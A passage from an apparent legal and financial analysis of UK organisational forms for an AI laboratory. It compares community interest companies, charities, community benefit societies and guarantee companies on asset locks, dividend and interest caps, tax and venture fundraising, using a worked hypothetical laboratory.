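The directors set the price, and the Regulations do not require an independent valuation. Directors must explain how they reached their figure on form CIC53, but only for gifts and sales below full value to asset-locked bodies that the articles do not name. Similarly, the company has to state the value of a transfer in its CIC report only if it made the transfer for less than full consideration. If the directors sell a model to an affiliate for £61m and believe, or claim to believe, that this is its full value, they have no undervalue to report and no consent to seek, so the CIC rules provide no outside check on the kind of sale that most needs one.

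An auditor might notice it. CICs follow the ordinary company rules on audit, according to *Community Interest Companies (CICs)* (2018) from the accountants' body ICAEW, so a laboratory of the example's size would need an audit. Auditors look for transactions with related companies and can challenge how the accounts present them. But they give an opinion on the accounts as a whole and don't certify that the laboratory got the best price for a model. A model that the laboratory developed itself may not appear in the accounts at anything close to its market value.

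The Regulator of Community Interest Companies' *Complaints about community interest companies* gives a breach of the asset lock as an example of serious mismanagement that might justify a formal investigation. But the Regulator does not envisage "pro-active supervision" of individual companies, and relies on reports and complaints. Preston goes further and claims that the office never investigates any CIC. Even if the Regulator did investigate, it would need expert help to decide whether £61m or £598m was the right figure, and nobody could complain about the sale without knowing it had happened.

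Founders can use the articles to fill some of this gap. The articles could require a valuation from a firm with no ties to either side before any transfer to an affiliate, investor or director, and require the company to publish the price and the main assumptions. They could also require approval from someone with no interest in the deal. These rules would make it much harder for the directors to choose a convenient forecast in private, though they would not make the forecasts accurate.

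### Decisions that the lock leaves open

A laboratory can obey all these rules and still build something dangerous. If it rents £100m of computing power at the market price, it receives full consideration, whether it uses the computers to test models for faults or to train one it does not know how to control. If it cancels its safety tests to save £5m, the money stays in the company, so no transfer takes place.

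The objects clause has to deal with these choices, and the Regulator's model articles are a poor starting point. Under both models, the company will carry on activities which benefit the community "and in particular (without limitation)" whatever the founders write in the blank. The words in brackets leave the company free to do anything else that benefits the community, so writing "test AI models for dangerous abilities" in the blank would not limit a laboratory to that work. Founders who want a narrow purpose must delete the bracketed words.

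The lock also does not determine who directs the work. The 2004 Act allows ministers to make rules on how a CIC appoints its directors, and the original Regulations stopped non-members from appointing a majority of the board. The 2009 amendments removed that limit. A new laboratory could now give the right to choose most of its directors to an independent safety trust, or to a cloud company in return for cheap computing, without making either a member.

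## Choosing between a CIC and other UK forms with asset locks

A laboratory can lock its assets without becoming a CIC. It could register as a charity. It could become a community benefit society, a business that its members own and run for the good of a community, and adopt the statutory lock available to such societies. Or it could stay an ordinary company limited by guarantee and write a ban on paying its members into its articles.

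| | CIC | Charity | Society with the statutory lock | Guarantee company with its own ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the lock | 2004 Act and Regulations | Charity law | 2006 Regulations, if the society opts in | Its articles |
| Can members remove it? | No | No | No | Yes, usually with 75% of the votes |
| Outside capital | Grants, loans, shares with capped dividends | Donations, grants, loans | Grants, loans, members' shares with modest interest | Grants, loans |
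| Tax on profits | As an ordinary company | Exempt on most income it spends on its purposes | As a company, but it can deduct interest on shares | As an ordinary company |
| Who can receive pay | Directors and staff | Staff; trustees only with special authority | Officers and staff, if the rules allow | Directors and staff |
| Who enforces the lock | The Regulator | Charity Commission | Financial Conduct Authority | Members, through the courts |

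The charity column describes England and Wales. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own charity regulators.

### A lock that members can delete

A company limited by guarantee is the easiest of these forms to set up, and the AI laboratory DeepMind once planned to become one. Such a company's articles typically require it to use all its income for its purposes and to give any remaining assets to a similar body when it closes. While those clauses are in place, they work much like an asset lock, and directors who paid the members would breach the company's constitution.

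However, the members can remove the clauses. Suppose the example laboratory had chosen this form and had five members and no debts. Four of them would hold 80% of the votes, enough to pass a special resolution deleting the ban without asking any regulator. The company could then close and divide £2bn among its members, giving each £400m before tax. Deleting the ban would have earned them nothing when the laboratory was new, but the incentive to delete it grows with the value of the assets it protects.

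The fifth member could ask a court to set the change aside on the ground that the others had not acted in good faith for the company's benefit. That is hard to prove, and the fifth member would gain £400m if the challenge failed. The people the laboratory was supposed to help could not sue, because the articles bind only the company and its members. A funder could sue only if it had put the restriction in its grant agreement.

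In a CIC the same resolution would achieve nothing, because the lock is compulsory.

Founders of an ordinary company can raise the voting threshold for changing a particular clause, as they can for the objects. But section 22 of the Companies Act 2006 lets the members change anything in the articles if they all agree, and they could plausibly do so with £400m on offer to each of them. A better protection is to admit a member whose own constitution bars it from taking any of the money. A typical charity would be an awkward choice, since its trustees might reasonably think that the charity would do more good with the £400m.

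The Law Commission of England and Wales notes in its *Review of the Co-operative and Community Benefit Societies Act 2014* (2024) that an asset lock applies generally, while a clause with a high voting threshold can target a specific concern. For example, founders could write a clause on exclusive licences or the testing of AI models, which no statutory lock mentions. Since a CIC is also a company, its founders can have both such clauses and the statutory lock.

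### Charities

Charity is a status an organisation can have in addition to its legal form, so a charity may be a company limited by guarantee. Charity law requires a charity to use all its assets for charitable purposes. A charitable company needs the Charity Commission's consent to change its objects or to change who gets its assets when it closes. If it stopped being a charity, the property it already held would still have to be used for charitable purposes.

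A charity's asset lock is tighter than a CIC's. The CIC lock restricts transfers, but charity law also restricts what the organisation does with the assets it keeps. A charitable laboratory could spend £100m on computing power only to further its charitable purposes, even if the computers were worth what it paid. A charity's purposes must also be exclusively charitable and for the public benefit, which is a stricter standard than the community interest test.

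Two AI safety organisations in Britain have become charities. According to the Charity Commission's *Safe AI London Ltd*, one of them, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA, legally Safe AI London Ltd), started as a company in June 2023 and registered as a charity on 14 January 2025. It provides buildings and services, and sponsors or carries out research. Its first object is to advance education in AI safety by supporting research, "publishing useful results" and contributing to public debate. Its second is to protect the public's safety and health by contributing to the safe development, use, governance and regulation of AI.

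The other is the Cooperative AI Foundation, which mainly makes grants. It registered in December 2022, according to *Cooperative AI Foundation*, a page that reproduces its register entry. Its objects also combine education with public safety. It promotes AI research, especially into ways to get AI systems to cooperate with each other and with people, and it must disseminate the useful results. In 2024 it had an income of £2.37m, spent £1.73m and employed six people.

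The register does not record why either of them chose to be a charity, but their objects give some idea of how a research charity has to behave. Charity law generally treats research as educational only if the public gets the useful results, so a charity could not keep its main findings secret for years to sell products based on them. It would have a better argument for holding back a dangerous result, particularly if protecting the public was one of its objects.

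Both sets of objects mention the regulation of AI, but charities, like CICs, face limits on political activity. A charity can campaign for a change in the law if it supports the charity's purposes, but it cannot exist for a political purpose.

A charity has no shareholders, so it cannot raise money by selling shares. It can take donations and grants, and borrow. That is enough for an organisation with six employees, but the example laboratory raised £100m from investors, which it could not have done as a charity.

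### Community benefit societies

Community benefit societies run local pubs, newspapers, renewable energy schemes and a lot of social housing. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) keeps their register. Its *Mutuals Registering Authority Report* (2025) counts more than 8,400 co-operative and community benefit societies, with combined assets of £223bn. Housing and social clubs each account for 26% of the total, while art, culture and education together make up 3%, so an AI laboratory would be an unusual applicant.

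A community benefit society can choose to adopt the statutory asset lock, on registration or later, under the *Community Benefit Societies (Restriction on Use of Assets) Regulations 2006*, unless it is a charity or a registered social landlord. To adopt it later, at least half the members must vote at a first meeting, with three-quarters of those voting in favour, and a simple majority must then approve it at a second meeting. In a society with 200 members, 75 votes in favour could be enough at the first meeting. Members cannot remove the lock once the society has adopted it, because the Regulations make the rule unalterable.

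A locked society may not "use or deal with" its assets except for the community's benefit, directly or indirectly, or in certain listed circumstances, such as repaying members' shares. Unlike the CIC lock, this wording covers the use of a computer as well as its sale, so on paper the FCA could ask whether training a particular model was for the benefit of the community. In practice, "indirectly" is broad enough that a laboratory could say the model would pay for safety research. The FCA, whose work as registrar involves societies such as community pubs and housing associations, also seems unlikely to want to rule on the matter.

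The FCA can order a community benefit society with an asset lock to end a breach, require an officer who knowingly took part to repay what the society lost, and direct the society to remove that officer. It may use these powers only as far as necessary to maintain confidence in community benefit societies, and its decisions have no effect while an appeal is pending. This delay could be serious if the asset is a file of model weights, which a buyer can copy in an afternoon. The FCA would do better to seek a court order before the transfer, which the Regulations allow when a breach is reasonably likely.

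Co-operatives UK's *Asset lock provisions*, part of the trade body's handbook, explains that the FCA requires every community benefit society, with or without the statutory lock, to have rules against distributing profits or assets to members. A society can amend a voluntary version of those rules if the FCA approves. Some societies prefer the voluntary version because a society with the statutory lock cannot later become a charity. The statutory lock would allow it to pass assets to non-charities, which charity law forbids.

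Unlike a charity, a society can raise money by selling shares. Many of these are withdrawable, meaning that members can get their money back from the society instead of finding a buyer. Societies usually pay modest interest on them, and the Law Commission has proposed capping the rate at what is needed to attract the money. Members normally have one vote each, however much they invest. The law limits an individual to £100,000 of withdrawable shares, so raising £100m from individuals in this way would take at least 1,000 people.

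Societies can issue other kinds of share, but none is likely to appeal to a venture fund. Even the new shares proposed in the *Co-operative Capital Bill*, which Lord John of Southwark introduced in the House of Lords in 2026 to help societies raise capital, would entitle holders to no more than face value on redemption.

### Reforms still waiting

Co-operatives, which trade mainly for the benefit of their members, do not yet have a statutory asset lock. The *Co-operatives, Mutuals and Friendly Societies Act 2023* lets the Treasury make regulations allowing co-operatives, friendly societies and mutual insurers to lock their assets, but does not require it to. The Law Commission reported in September 2024 that the Treasury had made none, and there is no sign of any since. *Doubling the co-operative and mutual sector* (Wright, June 2026) still called on the Treasury to modernise the law and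 add protections for common assets. A laboratory cannot use the 2023 Act today, and even with regulations the Act would not cover a company or a community benefit society.

The Law Commission has not yet finished its wider review of society law. It consulted until December 2024, and its final report and draft Bill were due in 2026, but Co-operatives UK says they will now appear in early 2027. The government will then have to decide whether to act. The report the Law Commission published in September 2026 came from a separate review of friendly societies.

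The Law Commission's provisional proposals would make societies more attractive to a laboratory. The statutory lock would apply to every community benefit society, including existing ones. Societies could set higher voting thresholds for changing chosen rules, as companies can, and a society with the statutory lock could become a charity. The Law Commission also wanted charitable societies to register with the Charity Commission, which they are currently exempt from doing. The law firm Capsticks, which acts for housing associations, reported in *The Law Commission Consultation* (2025) that the revised proposals would keep the exemption for housing associations. Because these are only proposals, founders choosing a form in 2026 should not rely on them.

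### Tax and pay

CICs get no automatic tax reliefs, according to a guide by the law firm Burges Salmon (2019). A CIC pays corporation tax like any other company, at a main rate of 25%. A charity pays no corporation tax on profits from trade that carries out its charitable purposes, if it spends those profits on the same purposes. It can also claim Gift Aid, which adds 25p to each £1 an individual taxpayer donates, and it gets at least 80% off business rates on the premises it uses for its work.

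The tax difference between a CIC and a charity may be smaller than it looks for a laboratory that spends everything it earns. Most research spending reduces taxable profit, so a CIC with £200m of income and £200m of research costs would have little or no profit to tax. If it instead had £200m of taxable profit to save for next year's computers, it would pay £50m in tax. CICs can also claim the tax credit for research and development, which charities cannot.

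A charity may have to set up a subsidiary for trade that only raises money, as Co-operatives UK notes of charitable societies. If a charitable laboratory sells safety tests to AI developers and accounting software to banks, for example, the tests could well be part of its charitable work, but the software is just a way to make money. A subsidiary can give its profits to the charity and pay no corporation tax on what it gives. However, if it gives away all its profits, it has none left to invest in its next product, and the charity can put money back only if that is a sound use of charitable funds.

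Like a CIC, a society pays corporation tax unless it is a charity, but it can deduct the interest it pays on its shares. A CIC pays dividends from after-tax profit. To pay investors £1m, a society needs £1m of profit before tax, while a CIC taxed at 25% needs about £1.33m. Investors in either could claim Social Investment Tax Relief, which cut their income tax bills, but the government closed it to new investments in April 2023.

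The rules on pay may matter more to founders. CIC directors can be paid, whereas charity trustees can be paid only if the charity's constitution, the Charity Commission or a court authorises it. Burges Salmon draws the same contrast but is a little too strict in saying that trustees cannot be paid. Charities normally have an unpaid board that employs a paid chief executive, so a charity's founder can usually have a salary or a vote on the board, but needs special permission to have both. The founder of a CIC can have both from the first day, although excessive pay would breach the asset lock.

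### Which form suits which laboratory

Charity status suits a laboratory that is funded mainly by grants, intends to publish its research, and sells products either as part of its charitable work or as a sideline. Its founders must be willing to answer to a board they do not control. In return, the laboratory gets the strictest asset lock and the best tax treatment.

A CIC makes more sense if product sales will pay for most of the research, especially if the products have no charitable purpose of their own. The laboratory can sell them directly, use its after-tax profits to develop the next product, and pay the founders who sit on its board. If it is limited by shares, it can also offer investors a capped return. But almost any AI laboratory could pass the CIC purpose test, so founders who choose a CIC for its flexibility need to put more work into the objects clause.

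The society form would suit a laboratory with many supporters, such as the universities and hospitals that use its software, who want a vote and do not expect large returns. It would be a poor fit for a laboratory that needs £100m quickly from a few investors.

An ordinary guarantee company is a reasonable choice for a group that has not yet decided what it will become. LISA spent about nineteen months as a company before it registered as a charity, and a guarantee company can also convert to a CIC. Converting back is much harder, so waiting has some value. But the members have to vote for the asset lock, and that vote is far easier to win while the company is worth very little than when the lock would cost each of them £400m.

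## Raising money under the dividend and interest caps

Founders who choose a CIC must also decide whether it will be limited by guarantee or by shares. This choice is permanent and limits the kinds of money the laboratory can raise.

### Money without shareholders

A CIC limited by guarantee relies mostly on earned income. The CIC Regulator expects trading to be the main source of finance for most CICs, and a laboratory could trade by testing models for other developers or doing contract work for a government department. It could also charge its members fees. Twenty companies each paying £250,000 a year would bring in £5m annually, though the laboratory's work would also have to benefit people outside those companies.

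The laboratory would not normally have to repay a grant, but funders often attach conditions, pay for one project at a time and change their priorities. The *Community Interest Companies Guidance* says funders tend to look more favourably on guarantee companies, and the Regulator's information pack warns that some grant-makers will not support companies that could pay dividends. Founders who choose the share form to attract investors may therefore lose some grants, even if the company never pays a dividend.

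Any CIC can borrow at normal commercial rates and offer its assets as security. It can also give a lender a floating charge, which covers a changing pool of assets, such as stock or unpaid customer bills. If the CIC breaks the loan terms, the charge attaches to whatever is in the pool at that point. The asset lock does not protect a CIC from its lenders, and it must pay its debts even if that means selling assets. An AI laboratory set up as a CIC could therefore lose its model weights if it pledged them for a loan.

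A CIC limited by guarantee can also take a loan whose interest depends on the company's performance. This is the closest it can get to selling shares, and the interest cap limits what the lender can earn.

### Two kinds of share company

A share CIC can raise money in all these ways and can also sell shares, including preference shares, which usually pay a fixed dividend before other shareholders receive anything. A CIC that has issued at least £50,000 of share capital can be a public limited company, the kind that may offer shares to the general public.

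The asset lock wording the founders choose determines who can receive dividends. Schedule 2 allows dividends only to asset-locked bodies, so it might suit a laboratory owned by several charitable universities. A laboratory that wanted to pay dividends to private investors would need Schedule 3. Under either schedule, the members must approve each dividend by resolution.

The cap does not apply to a dividend paid to an asset-locked body if the articles name that body or the Regulator consents. Directors cannot use this exemption if they know that a charity is holding the shares on trust for a private investor. Under the 2005 Regulations, exempt dividends do not count towards the cap on other shareholders' dividends. Suppose a charity named in the articles owns half the shares in the example laboratory, which has £200m of distributable profits. The private shareholders can receive up to 35%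 of that, or £70m. The charity can receive the same amount on its half, so the laboratory can pay out £140m in total.

Few founders have chosen Schedule 3. In November 2013, 1,107 of the 8,666 CICs on the register (about 13%) used it, according to the CIC Regulator's *Changes to the Dividend and Interest Caps for Community Interest Companies* (2013). About 10% used Schedule 2, and 78% were companies limited by guarantee.

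### From two dividend caps to one

The original rules capped private dividends in two ways. The total could not exceed 35% of distributable profits, and the dividend on each share could not exceed a percentage of its paid-up value, set at the Bank of England's base rate plus five percentage points. When the first CICs registered in July 2005, the base rate was 4.75%, so a share that had cost £100 could earn up to £9.75 a year. By the spring of 2009 the Bank had cut its rate to 0.5%, which reduced the maximum to £5.50, about what investors could earn from far safer companies.

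Sara Burgess, then the Regulator, consulted on the caps in 2009. From April 2010, the dividend limit on each share was 20% of its paid-up value, whatever the base rate. In the *Community Interest Company (Amendment) Regulations 2014*, ministers abolished this limit for dividends declared from 1 October 2014 but kept the 35% limit on total dividends. The interest cap rose in both 2010 and 2014.

| Period | Yearly limit on each share | Limit on total private dividends | Interest cap | Most the example laboratory could pay in dividends |
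|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 to April 2010 | Base rate plus 5 points | 35% of distributable profits | Base rate plus 4 points | £5.5m (with base rate at 0.5%) |
| April 2010 to September 2014 | 20% of paid-up value | 35% | 10% | £20m |
| Since October 2014 | None | 35% | 20% | £70m |

The last column assumes that private investors own all the shares, for which they paid £100m, and that distributable profits are £200m.

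The limit on each share was hardest on founders who had put in work instead of money. The CIC Regulator gave the example of four founders with one £1 share each, whose company makes £2,858. The 35% limit would leave £1,000 for dividends, or £250 each, but a 20% limit on each share would reduce that to 20p each. Raising the limit on each share to 40% would allow them 40p each.

Abolishing the per-share cap also ended any link between dividends and the amount invested. The official guidance still describes the dividend cap as a way to keep dividends in proportion to both investment and profits, but since 2014 it has only kept them in proportion to profits. If the example laboratory's founders had paid £1,000 at the start for a special class of share with a right to half of all dividends, they could now receive £35m a year, the same as investors who had put in £100m.

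Official material can be out of date. In an information pack dated June 2024, the CIC Regulator still described the dividend limit on each share and the 10% interest cap as current, almost ten years after both stopped applying.

### Arguments for and against loosening the caps

The 2014 changes followed a joint consultation by the Regulator and the Treasury, which was then designing a tax relief for social investment that has since closed. The consultation drew 81 responses, 38 of which answered the questions about the caps.

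| Question | For loosening | Against | No view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the double cap on dividends too cumbersome? | 22 | 9 | 7 |
| Should the dividend caps change? | 23 | 9 | 6 |
| Should the link to paid-up value go? | 21 | 7 | 10 |
| Should the interest cap change? | 17 (8 to raise it, 9 to remove it) | 10 | 11 |

Funders, investment bodies and CICs mostly wanted looser dividend caps, while organisations close to the co-operative movement mostly did not. Only six of the 38 respondents were CICs. An earlier survey by the CIC Association, a support body, gave the Regulator better access to CICs' views. The association sent the survey to 7,085 CICs and, based on the responses, recommended ending the dividend cap's link to the paid-up value of shares and doubling the interest cap to 20%.

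Supporters of change argued that an investor in a CIC could lose everything if it failed but could gain little if it succeeded. One fund manager reported that its funds had never invested in a CIC and were very unlikely to do so under the existing caps. Others complained that founders could not earn a reward for years of badly paid work. The double cap was also too complicated for the companies. Very few CICs had ever declared a dividend, and the Regulator found that almost all of those had calculated it wrongly.

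Opponents worried that CICs would become too much like ordinary companies and that people would therefore donate less to them. One respondent predicted that profit-seeking investors would gradually come to own CICs and "look for other ways to undermine the asset lock". The Regulator answered that the asset lock and the 35% limit would remain. This did not fully address the respondent's concern about how new owners would use their influence, because those owners could seek other ways to profit even if the 35% limit never changed.

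Three respondents wanted to raise the limit on total dividends to as much as 49%. The Regulator refused because a higher limit would leave less money for the community and would not change the limit on each share, which was causing most of the problems.

The evidence that the caps were holding CICs back was weaker than the Regulator claimed. Fewer than 25% of CICs were limited by shares, compared with more than 95% of ordinary companies. The Regulator also expected nearly 1,000 CICs to dissolve that year, many of them for lack of investment. But most CICs were guarantee companies, to which the dividend caps did not apply. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the minister who presented the changes to the House of Lords, answered that there was evidence that the double cap had put founders off the share form (Hansard, 2014).

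If the dividend cap was the main reason so few CICs were share companies, the 2010 increase should have helped. The maximum dividend on a £100 share rose from £5.50 to £20, yet the proportion of share companies barely moved. Burgess concluded that the remaining restrictions were still too tight. Another explanation is that most people who set up CICs do not want outside shareholders, or do not expect enough profit to interest them. The share form became hardly more common between 2014 and 2018, when Boeger and colleagues wrote, which supports this second explanation.

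### Interest that depends on performance

The interest cap applies only to loans whose interest rate is linked to the company's profits, its turnover or an item on its balance sheet, so ordinary loans are exempt. Without the interest cap, a company could avoid the dividend cap by promising a lender 90% of its profits as "interest".

The cap is 20% a year of the average amount owed over the previous 12 months. Suppose an investor lends the example laboratory £100m in return for 15% of its yearly profits before interest. If those profits are £50m, the investor gets £7.5m, well below the £20m cap. If they are £200m, the agreed interest is £30m, but the laboratory may pay only £20m and does not legally owe the rest. The investor's interest therefore falls with profits in a bad year but cannot rise above £20m in a very good one.

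The interest cap in force on the day of the agreement applies for the life of the loan. A laboratory that borrowed on these terms today could not pay more interest if the Regulator later raised the cap, and the lender would not receive less if the Regulator lowered it.

Respondents to the consultation were more divided about the cap on performance-linked interest than about the dividend caps. A workshop held by the Regulator found no clear support for changing it. The Centre for the Study of Financial Innovation, a think tank, reported the argument that performance-linked loans carried more than half the risk of shares, so a 10% cap was too low when shares could pay 20%. The Regulator doubled the cap to 20% in the same reforms that abolished the 20% limit on dividends per share.

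Lord Hodgson, who had led a government review of charity law, objected in the Lords that 20% was an extraordinarily high rate when the Bank of England's base rate was so low. He said an investor might agree easy performance targets with friendly managers and then collect close to what credit card companies charged. He suggested restoring the cap's link to the base rate. Neville-Rolfe replied that 20% was only a maximum, that it reflected the lender's risk, and that very few CICs paid performance-related interest.

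Hodgson had a point, because the Regulations do not require anyone outside the company to approve the targets. The asset lock gives some protection, since a laboratory that paid 20% to a lender who took almost no risk would arguably be paying more than the loan was worth. The interest cap does not cover fixed rates, but the same argument would apply to a fixed rate far above the market rate.

An investor who lends £100m to a guarantee CIC in this way can earn at most £20m a year. Shareholders in a share CIC could receive £70m, but the lender is due to get the £100m back on the loan's repayment date.

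### Losses come first

The dividend cap is a percentage of distributable profits, which the *Community Interest Company Regulations 2005* define as accumulated realised profits less accumulated realised losses. Profits that the company has already paid out or turned into share capital do not count. A profit is broadly "realised" when the company has received the money or can be reasonably certain of receiving it, so a laboratory cannot pay a dividend just because its directors now think a model is worth £500m.

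Accumulated losses delay dividends at a company that spends years on research before it sells anything. Suppose the example laboratory spends its £100m of share money and £200m of loans on research, building up losses of £300m, and then starts to make a profit of £200m a year. At the end of the first profitable year it still has £100m of accumulated losses, so it cannot pay a dividend. At the end of the second it has distributable profits of £100m and can pay private shareholders £35m.

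An ordinary company would also have to wait. *Distributable Profits*, on the accounting website IAS Plus, explains that no UK company can pay a dividend without accumulated profits, however much cash it has. But an ordinary company could pay out the whole £100m in the second year.

Both kinds of company can shorten the wait by cancelling share capital to write off old losses. The CIC rules should not prevent this, since shareholders receive nothing from the cancellation. But the cancellation could reduce how much they can later get back for their shares, so they would need to check the terms carefully.

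### Profits that the laboratory keeps

The same definition makes the cap looser than it first appears. If the laboratory pays out £70m of its £200m profit, the remaining £130m still counts as accumulated profit at the end of the following year. If it makes another £200m that year, it can pay out 35% of £330m, which is £115.5m.

| Year | Profit for the year | Accumulated profit before the dividend | Maximum private dividend | Carried into the next year |
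|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £200m | £200m | £70m | £130m |
| 2 | £200m | £330m | £115.5m | £214.5m |
| 3 | £200m | £414.5m | £145.1m | £269.4m |
| 4 | £200m | £469.4m | £164.3m | £305.1m |
| 5 | £200m | £505.1m | £176.8m | £328.3m |

Over the first five years, the laboratory can pay out £672m of the £1bn it earns, nearly twice the £350m it could pay out under a limit of 35% of each year's profit. By the tenth year, the maximum dividend is about £197m, almost all of that year's profit.

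This result depends on what the laboratory does with the money it keeps. If it spends the £130m on safety research or gives it to universities, its accumulated profits fall by that amount, so it starts the next year's calculation from £200m again and can pay £70m. If it leaves the £130m in the bank, the money still counts as accumulated profit. Money spent on computers also counts at first, then drops out gradually as the computers depreciate in the accounts.

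Official guidance describes a stricter rule, in which the cap is 35% of "profits" and the other 65% goes back into the company or to the community. It does not mention counting the 65% again. The *Briefing Note* from the law firm Gaby Hardwicke applies the 35% to the distributable profits "for each year" and rules out carrying forward unused dividend payments.

CICs can no longer carry forward unused dividend allowances, but this matters less than it seems to. Until 2014, a CIC that had paid less than the limit on a share could use the difference within the next four years. Ministers removed this rule because it had no purpose once the per-share limit had gone. Profits that a CIC retains still count towards the total to which the remaining cap applies. If the example laboratory saved all its profits for five years, it would have £1bn and could pay £350m at once, the same total as five yearly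 dividends of £70m.

The Regulations support the looser reading of the yearly calculation. The *Amendments Coming into Force on 6th April 2008* removed a reference to older company law from the definition but kept the word "accumulated", and guidance cannot override that wording. Even so, a board that planned to pay out almost all of a year's profit should take legal advice and speak to the Regulator first. It would have to explain its calculation in the public CIC report, and a reasonable person might question whether the company still worked for the community.

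A CIC can set lower limits than the law does, so founders who want the stricter rule can add a clause to the articles limiting private dividends to 35% of the profit made in that financial year. Like any other extra restriction, the clause would need protection against a later vote to remove it.

### What an investor's stake is worth

Investors can put a value on a steady stream of dividends by dividing the yearly amount by the return they want. At 10%, the example laboratory's possible dividends have these values:

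- **Ordinary company:** £200m / 0.10 = £2bn, or 20 times the £100m invested.
- **CIC paying 35% of each year's profit:** £70m / 0.10 = £700m, or seven times the investment.
- **CIC under the 2010 to 2014 rules:** £20m / 0.10 = £200m, or twice the investment.

If the laboratory left all its undistributed profit in the bank and paid the maximum dividend each year, the dividends would be worth about £1.7bn rather than £700m, even if the money in the bank earned no interest. Each £1 of profit would produce a dividend of 35p straight away, then 35% of the remaining 65p a year later, and so on. At a 10% discount rate, those payments are worth 0.35 / (1 − 0.65/1.10), or about 86p.

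An AI laboratory is more likely to spend hundreds of millions of pounds on research than leave them in the bank, so £700m is the more realistic figure, which is still a large return on £100m. The calculations also assume that the laboratory succeeds and that its profits last for ever. An investor who gave it a one-in-ten chance of success would expect to get back only £70m from the CIC, compared with £200m from the ordinary company. That difference would matter to venture capital funds, which expect many of their companies to fail.

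The cap is also only a maximum, so the directors may decide to reinvest everything for ten years. Ordinary shareholders have no right to a dividend until the company declares one. Investors could negotiate for preference shares with a fixed dividend, but the company would have to pay it from the same 35%.

### Getting the money out

Many investors would rather sell their shares eventually than collect dividends for decades. The laboratory itself can buy the shares back only at their paid-up value, £100m in all, and the same limit applies if it closes. If it had £2bn left after paying its debts, the shareholders could receive £100m plus any dividends already due to them, and £1.9bn would go to an asset-locked body. The £100m does not rise with inflation, so after 20 years of 3% inflation it would buy what £55m buys today.

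The remaining option is for shareholders to sell their shares to another investor. Several respondents to the 2013 consultation believed that shareholders could not sell CIC shares for more than their paid-up value. The CIC Regulator recorded that this belief was widespread and wrong. The information pack gives the example of an investor who pays a shareholder £5 for a share for which the company originally received £3.50.

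Before 2014 a buyer had little reason to pay more than a share's paid-up value, because the dividend limit depended on what the company had originally received for it. Someone who bought a £100 share for £200 could still receive no more than £20 a year. Today each of the example laboratory's million shares could pay up to £70 a year, so a buyer who wanted a 10% return could reasonably offer £700.

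Finding that buyer may be difficult. The directors have two months to turn down a new shareholder. This power helps a laboratory keep out an unsuitable owner but makes the shares harder to sell. It would also complicate a stock market listing, since exchanges normally expect shares to be freely tradable. Buyers who expected trouble selling the shares later might want a return of 15% instead of 10%, and at 15% the £70m a year is worth £467m.

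Shareholders in an ordinary company can also sell the whole business to a larger company, which will pay for the chance to take all the future profits or merge the business into its own. Someone who buys every share in a CIC gains control of it, but the asset lock and the dividend cap still apply. The price therefore depends almost entirely on the capped dividends, unless the buyer hopes to gain from control in some other way.

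The Regulator predicted in 2013 that investors would begin to trade CIC shares once the per-share limit was removed, and reported that shares in a number of CICs already had market prices. One respondent doubted there was enough trading to produce reliable prices. That doubt still seems reasonable for a company the size of the example laboratory, because few CICs have paid dividends that a buyer could use as a guide. The laboratory's investors might hold shares worth £700m on paper and find no one willing to pay that much.

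## Why high-growth technology firms rarely become CICs

Hard-to-sell shares are a serious problem for a start-up that plans to grow on investors' money, because venture investors usually expect to sell within about ten years. Few such start-ups seem to have become CICs, although the data are poor.

### How many technology CICs there are

Nobody appears to have published a count of technology firms that are CICs. The UK Third and Civil Society Sector Database holds the founding statements of CICs but not their industry codes, which researchers would have to add from other records. The closest substitute is *Community interest companies*, a page of estimates on the law firm Brabners' website. It covers 7,562 CICs in the north of England, excluding those with more than 250 employees or £10m of turnover. The six most common sectors include education, the arts and health, but not information and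 communication, the category that includes most software companies.

The number of CICs with share capital is also uncertain. In November 2013, about 22% had shares, and about 13% could pay dividends to private investors. If those proportions still held in March 2025, roughly 8,000 of the 37,081 CICs on the register had shares, and about 4,700 could pay dividends to private investors.

Brabners also estimates that 87 of the UK's 32,415 CICs have received investment, worth £37.8m in total. That is about one CIC in 370, with an average of £434,000 per recipient. Brabners' page does not define investment, so the total may include money that did not buy shares. Even if all of it did, the total is less than two-fifths of what the example laboratory raised from its first investors. There is no well-documented case of a CIC raising money from a conventional venture capital fund, though small private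 deals may have gone unreported.

Some technology firms are CICs. FinTech Scotland's *Mydex* describes one in Edinburgh that gives people personal data stores, where they keep their data and decide who sees it. Others, such as the chip-design organisation lowRISC, work alongside ordinary companies.

Academic research does little to fill the gap. Boeger and colleagues discuss the caps and the low number of share companies, but they don't measure how much the caps hold back a company that wants to grow. A study by Social Enterprise UK and the University of Worcester compares how often CICs and other businesses register and dissolve, but this offers little evidence about how they raise money. A proper test would follow CICs and similar ordinary companies that looked for investment at the same time, and nobody seems to have done one. The explanations below therefore rest on arithmetic, consultation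 responses and tax statistics.

### A fund with ten investments

Venture capital funds rely on a few very large successes because most of the young companies they buy shares in disappoint. In 2016 Benedict Evans, then at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, published figures from Horsley Bridge, an investor in venture funds. The figures covered more than 7,000 investments made between 1985 and 2014. About half returned less than the fund had paid, while the best 6% returned at least ten times the amount invested and produced about 60% of all returns.

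Suppose a fund puts £10m into each of ten companies. Six fail, two keep their value, and one triples. The tenth is the example laboratory, where £10m buys a tenth of the shares. If the laboratory is an ordinary company, it is worth £2bn and the fund's stake is worth £200m. If it is a CIC that pays out 35% of each year's profit, it is worth £700m to its shareholders, so the stake is worth £70m.

| Value of the fund's stakes | All ordinary companies | Only the laboratory is a CIC | All ten are CICs |
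|---|---|---|---|
| Six failures | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Two that keep their value | £20m | £20m | £7m |
| One that triples | £30m | £30m | £10.5m |
| The example laboratory | £200m | £70m | £70m |
| **Total, from £100m invested** | **£250m** | **£120m** | **£87.5m** |

The last column assumes that the dividend cap reduces the value of every stake by the same 65%.

Over ten years, £250m is a return of about 9.6% a year and £120m is about 1.8%. Fund managers also charge fees. If these came to £2m a year, the fund's backers would have paid in £120m altogether. With the laboratory as a CIC, they would make no profit, because the cap would apply to the one company that succeeded.

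To match the £200m stake, the laboratory would have to do well enough to be worth £5.7bn as an ordinary company. Alternatively, a fund manager could accept the cap if CIC status made success nearly three times as likely. CIC status might help the laboratory win public contracts or attract idealistic researchers, but an effect that large is hard to believe.

Before 2014 the result would have been even worse, because the old per-share limit would have capped the same stake at about £20m.

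Some funds exclude most CICs on legal form alone. Edinburgh Innovations' *OCC Launch 20 FAQs* (2024) states that a University of Edinburgh investment scheme accepts only private companies limited by shares, so CICs limited by guarantee, the most common kind, could not apply.

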